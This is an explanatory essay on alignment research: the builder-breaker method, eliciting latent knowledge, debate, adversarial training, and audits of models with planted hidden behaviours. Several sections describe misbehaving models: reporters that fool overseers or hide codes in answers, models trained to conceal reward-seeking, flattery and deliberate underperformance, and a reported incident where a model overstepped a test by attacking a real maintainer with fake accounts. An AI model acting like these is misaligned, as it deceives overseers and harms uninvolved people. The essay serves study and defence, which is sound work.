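Christiano's simplest example is a system that, like SmartVault, picks the plan whose predicted footage people would rate highest. It learns to predict the ratings from human feedback.

The breaker answers the builder's proposal with a story in which the predictive model comes to represent the world more accurately than the raters do. Some plans would give the system influence that the raters can't see, which it could use to feed the cameras a fake scene. A fake scene can look better than anything that could really happen, so the search picks one of those plans.

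Adding detail shows whether the story makes sense. Perhaps the system changes some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands, then sends a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If its job was to design a computing cluster, it could corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Any of these details might contradict another part of the story or a known fact about the world. If the breaker can't fix the contradiction, the story fails and the proposal survives. If the story holds together, the builder has to repair the proposal or add an explicit assumption about the world that rules the story out. The breaker must respect that assumption from then on.

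Christiano thought this failure was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. Under his rules, that was enough to reject plain human feedback and look for something better.

Most rounds start with a much vaguer proposal. The breaker tries to defeat a whole class of algorithms at once, and if that doesn't work, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues also let the breaker tell a vague story, as long as the breaker could make it precise if challenged. They compare this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal because any colleague could write out the missing steps.

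A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that the method resembles counterexample-guided search, a technique from research on programming languages. Let $x$ be a proposal and $y$ a plausible situation, and let $P(x,y)$ mean that the proposal is safe in that situation. The aim is to establish that

$$\exists x\;\forall y:\; P(x,y)$$

Nobody can check every situation, so the searcher keeps a list of the counterexamples found so far, and each new proposal has to handle all of them. The searcher then looks for a situation that breaks the proposal, adds it to the list, and tries again. The search ends when no situation breaks the latest proposal. Software can sometimes establish that none does, but in alignment research the search ends when people can't think of any more counterexamples. They may have missed one, just as a failed attack on a defense leaves open the possibility that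 another attack would succeed.

Christiano would count either of two outcomes as a victory. One is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. Researchers would then build and test it, which he expects to take far more work than the theory. The other is a general account of why the task is impossible, which researchers might reach by combining the failure stories for each proposal. That account would help them identify the facts about real AI systems that any working method would have to rely on.

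### The diamond in the vault

The report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) applies the builder-breaker method to SmartVault over several rounds. The system has a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show, and a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The builder's baseline proposal is to train the reporter only on situations that people can judge with confidence.

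To attack this, the breaker has to say how the predictor might work inside. Christiano and colleagues assume that it uses a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. One variable might stand for the voltage on a wire and another for what is at a certain point in the room. The predictor takes the information it has, such as the start of the video and the planned actions, and calculates probabilities for the other variables. In this imaginary case, people also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables.

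The builder hopes training will produce a direct translator, a reporter that finds the predictor's variables for the diamond's location and puts them into human terms. The breaker describes a different reporter, the human simulator, which uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

In training, people can always tell what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ when a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it's still there. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. When they mislabel 5 of 1,000 situations, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 995.

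The breaker only has to show that nothing in the proposal prevents training from producing the human simulator, not that training would produce it. But the reporter's answer must be clearly wrong, and the predictor must clearly have the right information. The example uses a diamond because whether a diamond has left the room is much less open to argument than whether a plan is good for people.

The builder's first repair is to have a trusted person operate the vault, attempt the theft while trying to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers gets the answer wrong in training, which should favour the direct translator.

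The breaker replies with a better human simulator that checks all hundred weaknesses. It gets a perfect score in training because the operator can use only tricks that a person could understand. It still fails if the SmartVault system later corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows.

**AI assistants could teach people more.** If people understood as much as the predictor does, they could label those cases too. Several well-known proposals, including debate between AI systems, aim to extend human understanding in this way. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work, but object that they may take too much computation to be competitive. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. Training the predictor may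 likewise take far less than training assistants that can bring people up to its level.

**Penalize complexity.** The builder now stops trying to find better training data and looks at the reporter itself. Training could choose the reporter $r$ that minimizes

$$L(r)+\lambda K(r)$$

where $L$ measures wrong answers in training, $K$ measures the reporter's complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how much complexity matters. Both reporters answer perfectly in training, so the simpler one wins. The direct translator seems simpler, because it needs only a kind of dictionary, while the human simulator needs a full model of how a person reasons.

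But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor becomes larger and less like a person. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe and the dictionary takes 1 million, so the penalty favours the direct translator. With a much larger predictor, the dictionary might take 100 million bits, while the human simulator would still take about 10 million because people haven't changed. The penalty would then favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

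**Penalizing late information.** The predictor must compute whether a theft will happen before it can compute what the camera will show afterwards. The builder therefore rewards reporters that use only the early parts of the calculation. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it's still uncertain whether the theft will happen, but already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can answer "safe" at that point by reporting what people will believe, so the reward encourages the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

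Some of the report's counterexamples are weaker than these. One repair penalizes reporters for heavy computation, which might favor the direct translator because it can reuse the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen training set would make this repair succeed. They ended up unsure whether there was one fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical ones. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

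### The prize contest

In early 2022, ARC invited the public to play the builder. It had by then listed features that the imaginary world might have, such as a predictor much larger than the human model and tampering that no later evidence would reveal. ARC required each proposal to work in a world with all of these features at once, or to show that some of them were impossible. A proposal won at least $5,000 if the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it, even though it hadn't solved the problem.

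The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to 8 of the 25 people who had submitted a total of 30 proposals. The contest eventually received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 top prize, which ARC had offered for an idea it hadn't considered that either was promising enough or took a new idea to break.

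ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families and published a counterexample to each. The table gives five of the families.

| Proposal | Reason for hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake | The reporter uses the internal state as a source of randomness and picks any story that fits the video |
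| Reward answers that help another AI system | Honest answers should contain useful information | The reporter hides a code in answers that people can't check |
| Penalize sudden changes in the answers | The human simulator's answer flips when a fake screen goes up just too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
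| Train reporters for a series of slowly improving predictors | Each honest reporter should need only a small update | The predictor may start to use a completely different way of representing the world |
| Alter one answer inside the predictor and see whether the others change sensibly | Honest answers reflect the predictor's own sense of cause and effect | The reporter detects the alteration and works out what a person would expect to follow |

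The second row shows how the breaker had to work harder as proposals improved. At first, the reporter could hide its code in the wording of its answers. ARC thought such tricks were almost always available, so proposals they defeated earned only honourable mentions. Better proposals stripped out the wording and checked the answers against each other. The breaker then had to assume that the world contains facts that nothing else constrains, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC called this a substantive extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it. Forcing a more pessimistic assumption about the world is some progress, but it is not evidence that the proposal works.

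ARC learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but it had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how similar the entries were. This could mean that ARC had already found most of the obvious ideas, or that people who had read the same long report tended to think alike. ARC admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

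The contest also taught people the method. One participant, commenting on *ARC's first technical report*, said that most of the value had come from seeing the builder and breaker in action. A later reviewer praised the report but noted that, to their knowledge, nobody had solved the problem.

### Failure stories and executed attacks

An executed attack, such as Carlini's on Sabre, proves that a particular system fails on particular inputs. A report of an attack can be wrong, as the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report was, but other people can find such mistakes by checking the attacked images.

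A sound failure story shows that nothing in the proposal rules the failure out, and it often shows this for a whole class of proposals. It doesn't prove that any system will fail. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who won one of the contest's prizes, writes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that people often mistake such stories for predictions. For example, they conclude that alignment researchers are sure an AI system trained with rewards will take control of its own reward signal. The breaker claims only that rewards can't rule this out, because a system that wants to control the signal can also earn high rewards in training.

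A large advantage of stories is that they can test systems nobody has built. A story needs only a description of the training method and an assumption about what the training produced, whereas an attack needs a model to run on. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought models were too weak to show many of the failures that worried them, and feared there might be little time between the first model that could show such a failure and the first that could do serious harm. They also said they could check many proposals on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

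The disadvantage is that a story can contain a mistake that no experiment will reveal. Christiano gives an example from his own work, a proposal called imitative generalization. The idea was to search for a description of the world that people can understand and use to predict the video themselves. People who understood the description could also use it to tell whether someone had hacked the camera.

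In Christiano's story, the AI system describes the world in terms of atoms. The computer that stores the video is also made of atoms, so the system can read the video directly off its simulation of that computer. A statement about how atoms relate to diamonds or people would make the description longer without improving its predictions, so the search leaves it out. People then have no way to ask the system about the diamond, even though its predictions are excellent.

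Christiano then noticed that this was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physical events that include the computer itself. That ruled out the story, so for a short time the proposal again had no known way to fail.

But he found he could repair the story. The AI system has to describe some of the world in rough, high-level terms, but those terms could still be more detailed than human concepts, or very different from them. People would then have the same trouble connecting the description to diamonds. Christiano concluded that this version could probably happen and went back to looking for a better proposal.

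A commenter asked why people wouldn't simply notice that they couldn't predict the things they cared about, and tell the system to search again. Christiano's discussion of a similar case suggests that developers who refuse to use the best available model because they don't understand it will fall behind those who use it anyway.

The repaired story is more believable than the original but also vaguer, so it is harder to refute. An attacker can't rescue a failed attack this way, because the model either makes a mistake or doesn't. The main protection against endless rescues is the rule that a breaker must be able to make the story precise on request. Christiano's original story failed only because it was specific enough for him to find the contradiction.

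When nobody can think of a failure story, it is also hard to tell whether the proposal is safe or the breakers lack imagination. One could test the breakers by planting flaws in alignment proposals, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in image classifiers, but the flaws people know how to plant are probably the ones breakers already look for.

### Unrealistic models and undefined words

Christiano thinks an alignment proposal should have to work for a network that reasons with one tidy Bayes net or simulates atoms, even though no neural network is likely to do either. He argues that powerful models will probably do some similar things as part of a messier process, and he has not seen a proposal that works because a model is complicated. A messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts. He therefore doubts that a proposal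 that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning.

Carlini and colleagues defend the artificial 8/255 limit in much the same way, but the argument is weaker for alignment because attacks on image classifiers are tested on a real classifier, while the breaker invents the model. If a proposal relies on something that real networks do and the invented one doesn't, the breaker would reject it even though it works.

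The method depends on which failure stories count as plausible. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo arranged attitudes on a scale. At the lenient end, researchers are satisfied if they can explain how a proposal would work. As the scale gets stricter, they ask whether failure is the most likely outcome, then whether it is plausible, then whether it is logically and physically possible. The strictest want an explicit argument that the proposal won't fail, with premises that are each very likely to be true. Kokotajlo placed Christiano in the middle and pointed out that a loose enough meaning of "plausible" would push him towards the strict end. Christiano saw no need for a firm line. He hopes that the best remaining failure story for each new proposal will become less and less believable until it is obviously absurd.

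Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had a more practical worry. Nobody can fully control what a system learns or how it will act in new circumstances, and a breaker could raise that against every proposal. Christiano answered that a breaker's story has to explain how something bad happens, including what the model learned, why that worked well in training, and why it later leads to harm. He assumes a story is plausible until someone shows otherwise, adds detail a limited number of times, and then judges it. Shah liked the approach but said it took a kind of intuition he didn't have. ARC's experience with the contest suggests that even the people who invented the game find some of these judgements difficult.

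The report on ELK uses only clear-cut cases. Christiano and colleagues don't define what it means for a model to "know" that the diamond is gone. They argue that a definition isn't needed while every proposal still fails in cases where the answer is obvious, and that reaching a case where the answer is debatable would be a sign of progress.

### The comparison with cryptography

Theoretical computer scientists also look for worst cases, but they can specify theirs exactly. A theorist who claims that an algorithm is slow on some network can write down every point and link in it, but nobody can write down every fact about an imaginary world. Christiano accepts that this difference is real and gives theorists better grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case. But he says that theorists also start with loose ideas, such as a network of two dense clusters joined by only a couple of links,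 and rarely need to specify the whole network.

He also compares alignment with the early days of modern cryptography. Cryptographers began with informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and gradually developed exact definitions. One is semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message reveals nothing useful about its contents to anyone without the key.

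Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, asked why this comparison didn't make Christiano more pessimistic, since attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs. Christiano replied that a theorist could usually have described those attacks in advance, because the proofs didn't cover them, and that people hadn't made security a priority. Certified image classifiers also failed under lighting changes that their proofs didn't cover. It is encouraging if people can foresee such failures, but they still have to look for them and act on what they find.

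### Does the game lead researchers astray?

Demski sees the game as cooperative, despite the adversarial names "builder" and "breaker". Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The breaker tries to keep them from accepting a bad plan, and the builder tries to keep them from rejecting a good one. A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only small technical faults, that is evidence in the plan's favor.

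Demski also thinks the game doesn't have to be about the worst case. A builder can claim that a plan will probably work, and the breaker then has to find failures likely enough to matter. Suppose a plan needs at least one of ten coins to come up heads. The breaker can object that there is about a 0.1% chance of all ten coming up tails, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance of all tails would be too small to matter.

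Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the game pushes people into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He argued that each time the breaker raises a speculative danger, the builder designs around it, and after enough rounds the proposals have little to do with real AI systems. His example is a model that first learns by imitating people and then receives a reward whenever it approaches a diamond. The breaker says it might learn to care about the reward instead of the diamond. Turner suspected the model would learn about diamonds first, because it wouldn't yet have a detailed idea of its own training. He thought researchers should find out which conditions lead to each result, but in his experience they tended to conclude that simple reward training was hopeless.

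Demski replied that the builder can make Turner's argument, and that if an assumption can be tested, the builder can test it next. He admitted to a bias against such tests, because he doubts that results from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. Turner agreed that he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, and that he mostly meant that experiments can settle some of the questions.

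That answers the objection to the rules, but not the objection to how people use them. The ELK contest came close to what Turner described. Entrants had to handle a growing list of unpleasant features at once, whether or not such situations would arise in practice. A builder who offered evidence that one of the features was rare would not have won, because the feature had to be impossible.

### From stories to conjectures

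The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards more precise questions. After the contest, it published a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. ARC described this work as central to its approach at the time to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

The work had become more concrete by 2025, when the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considered a detector that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would like to know how often the detector would go off, even if that is too rare for random testing to show. Suppose it goes off only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance that it goes off is then $10^{-18}$, and random testing would take about $10^{18}$ trials to find a case. Someone who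 knew how the detector worked could measure each condition separately and multiply the probabilities, which would take about three million trials.

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every neural network. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. ARC's first attempt said that there is always an estimator $G$ and an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the list of weights, such that

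$$\Big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\Big)^2\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, and the estimator may take about as long as running the network on those samples. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, for instance, it has to be as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples. It also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

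This version is flawed because the explanation could just state the answer, and the estimator could copy it without learning anything about the network. ARC repaired the conjecture by requiring good estimates across a large set of randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for the explanation to list every answer. This is the same cycle of proposal, counterexample and repair as in the vault example, but the claim is now precise enough that a mathematician could try to refute it. Its weakness is that "mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

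Researchers have made progress on easier versions of the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a staff member's personal account, describes an algorithm that beats random sampling on a simple type of neural network. The result holds on average over random weights, so it doesn't cover every network, and trained networks don't have random weights. The center has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for such networks.

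Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. ARC used this idea in 2022 to defeat contest entries that tried to recognize the human simulator by its structure. In the worst case, the same idea also threatens ARC's own plan, because studying a network's weights would be useless if they were scrambled this way. To address this, ARC proposes to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it appears. According to the same account, this part of the agenda has "a lot of half-baked thoughts", and ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

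Christiano had described roughly this path for cryptography, from informal stories to definitions that people can argue about precisely. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he became its executive director again, he calls the agenda a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". The bet depends on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, but he gives less than even odds that these explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviours themselves. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within 6 to 12 months.

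Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% isn't directly comparable, because it had no deadline and was about finding a proposal that looked good on paper. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues called solving the worst case ARC's "plan A". He now describes ARC's approach as the best single backup in case existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of such a failure at 20–30%. He also thinks that most alignment researchers should be studying how real AI systems learn and behave.

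## Alignment proposals that were put to the test

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue about a question while a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each can improve its chances by exposing the other's mistakes. Debate became one of the best-known alignment proposals, and Christiano later helped to find a serious flaw in it.

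Debate is meant to let a person judge an argument that is far too long to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function, and the opponent disputes one step that relies on a software library. Soon they disagree only about which version of the library the program uses, and the judge can look that up. If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one.

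### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what happened when people played this game. One debater defended the right answer to a physics question, and the other defended a wrong one.

The dishonest debaters soon found weaknesses in the rules. Some gave evasive answers, so the researchers made both sides state definite claims and debate one disputed claim at a time. Some said something ambiguous early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate.

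The scoring also had to be fixed because it rewarded overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the true outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore switched to a rule that penalizes overconfidence. With logarithmic scoring, for instance, the honest debater has the better average score, −0.098 compared with −0.184.

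They had no fix for the next problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error, where neither side knows where the error is.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number $X$ and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't say which, because anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number by narrowing down the range. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the proof behind the fast test has a mistake somewhere, without saying where.

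Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why mistakes are easier to find in one argument than in the other. But they built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and couldn't find a feature that reliably identified them. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

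If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking ten steps at random finds the error 1% of the time. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments about the physics questions had around 30 steps each with less than half written out, so in full each would have had about 60 or more. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If 60 steps each have an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 55%.

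Earlier theoretical results had made debate look much more powerful. They showed that a judge with limited time could settle questions whose full arguments are exponentially long, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and others had already pointed out that real debaters might be unable to compute the best move. The experiments then showed that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose. The evidence is a set of worked examples, from which we can't estimate how often a judge would choose the wrong answer.

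Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may still let people check some arguments they couldn't follow unaided, but only if the argument is small compared with the computation used in training, or would still hold despite a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### A repair for sturdy arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of an error, in proportion to its size, and loses points for predicting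 it wrongly.

Suppose the prover presents ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says 90% is too low, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time out of ten. The average is zero, so hiding the flaw earns nothing. If all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, the same move earns 0.1 points every time.

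An estimator can also use low probabilities to cast doubt on a good argument. To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add an assumption about the argument, which they call stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

If 8 of 12 studies find a drug effective, two of those eight would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that most studies find it effective. When two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong, the conclusion is certain to change, while each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being one of the wrong ones, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that needs all 12 of its steps is less sturdy. A single wrong step ruins it, and each step has only a 1 in 12 chance of being that one, so $\rho$ is 12.

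The main theorem compares what an honest prover and a dishonest one can expect to earn. Let $d$ be the depth to which the players break down the claim. If the argument is $\rho$-stable and the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly, an honest prover can earn at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

on nearly every question, against any estimator. Against any given prover, some estimator can hold the average earnings to

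$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error term that the estimator can shrink by doing more work. If $\eta$ is small enough, a prover who often gives wrong answers must earn less than an honest one.

The difference in rewards can be tiny. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256, so $\eta$ has to be well below 0.004. With $\rho=12$ and the same $d$, the guaranteed reward is 1/20,736. The size of the estimator in the proof grows with $1/\eta^2$ and also with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each round. For three claims $2^{3q}$ is 512, and for twelve it is about 69 billion. This is a drawback because arguments are usually stronger when they rest on many pieces of evidence. But the proof gives only an upper limit on the estimator's size, and a smaller one may exist.

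If an argument isn't stable, an estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may lose as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. They think the assumption of stability is natural for science and law, where conclusions often rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. It doesn't fit the long physics arguments that caused trouble in 2020, where a single mistake could invalidate the conclusion.

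The first published version of the repair's main theorem was also wrong, because its definition of stability used the probability of each claim given the others instead of the probability of each claim by itself. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and became co-authors. The corrected theorem describes players who choose nearly the best possible strategies. Experiments are needed to find out whether training real models would produce such players.

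### A filter for injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried adversarial training on a harmless task that stood in for one where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Christiano had suggested the project, and they carried it out at Redwood Research.

A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes the next one. A classifier then estimates the probability that a character is injured in the new sentence, and blocks the sentence if that probability is too high. The goal was to let almost no injuries through without making the stories worse.

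"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" reports training a classifier on 166,210 labelled passages to detect descriptions of injuries, then attacking it in three rounds and retraining it after each. In the first round, contractors tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

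The classifiers could be very cautious because the language model could replace any sentence they blocked. The final one blocked any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury, which threw out about a quarter of the harmless sentences. In comparisons with unfiltered text, readers preferred the filtered text 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary text. In a test set with 2,447 injuries, the first and last classifiers each missed two. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. So even a test with over 100,000 passages, each labelled by at least two people, couldn't show whether three rounds of training had made the classifier any safer.

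The time it took to find a failure was more informative.

| Contractors' method | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

By this measure, the classifier became about twice as hard to break. But someone with the tool could still have found about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37, so both versions fail a worst-case standard.

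The remaining failures also seemed less serious. One researcher rated the severity of ten examples that fooled each classifier, without knowing which classifier each example came from, and those from the later classifiers got lower scores. The worst example for the first classifier was a conversation that made it clear someone had lost a hand, while the worst for the last only hinted at a death that had already happened.

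When the researchers used the tool themselves, however, they found more blatant failures, including direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. The contractors had tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers, so their results made the last classifier look safer than it was, much as weak attacks did for the image defenses.

Ziegler and colleagues reported this problem in their paper. They claimed only that the training had helped against attacks like those they had trained on. They called for stronger attackers and better ways to measure very low failure rates. They suspected that many mistakes came from the classifier's small size, but expected to be in much the same situation with larger models.

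### Searching for planted flaws

The injury project had a clear definition of failure, but an auditor who examines a new AI system may not know what kind of failure to look for. To test how well auditors do, researchers can plant a bad behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly planted failures in image classifiers.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams of people found the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test.

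Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in models, including flattering the user, inventing citations, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that showed it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Using all four combinations of training for each behaviour produced 56 models.

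This second round of training made confessions much rarer, but the models kept the planted behaviours. Training a model not to admit to a behaviour, or not to show other signs of it, may therefore hide the behaviour without removing it.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With only ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The table shows the results when it also had one of five tools.

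| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

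In the three best set-ups, a separate model wrote a varied collection of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, these methods did no better than ordinary chat. The auditor often didn't try them, and it never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The second tool helped uncover some models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. But when the auditor had such a model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

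The tool meant to increase honesty made the auditor perform worse. It often led models to admit to problems they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. Other tools produced good evidence, but the auditor misread it. For example, Petri's summaries directly described one model becoming increasingly cheerful over a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded an average of 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

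Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has one of these behaviours, and an audit finds nothing. If such audits detect 22.2% of planted behaviours, the chance that the model is clean rises only to 56%. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group, and that detection rate would raise the chance to 88%. Both figures are generous because they assume that someone can tell when one of the ten guesses is right. The tests also used behaviours planted in one base model, and problems that arise by accident may be easier or harder to find.

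Auditors can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare a set of models, some of which did badly on certain tests on purpose. The others were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team tried to tell the two kinds apart and misclassified most of the models. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every model that had been underperforming. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it less reliable for detecting deliberate underperformance than for removing it.

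### When a model recognizes the test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 went beyond what the exercise permitted in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

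The model had written that the people it was attacking were "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model regularly summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the situation.

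After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section that said not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would have given the right answer if asked what it should do, but that answer would have misled testers about how it acts. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

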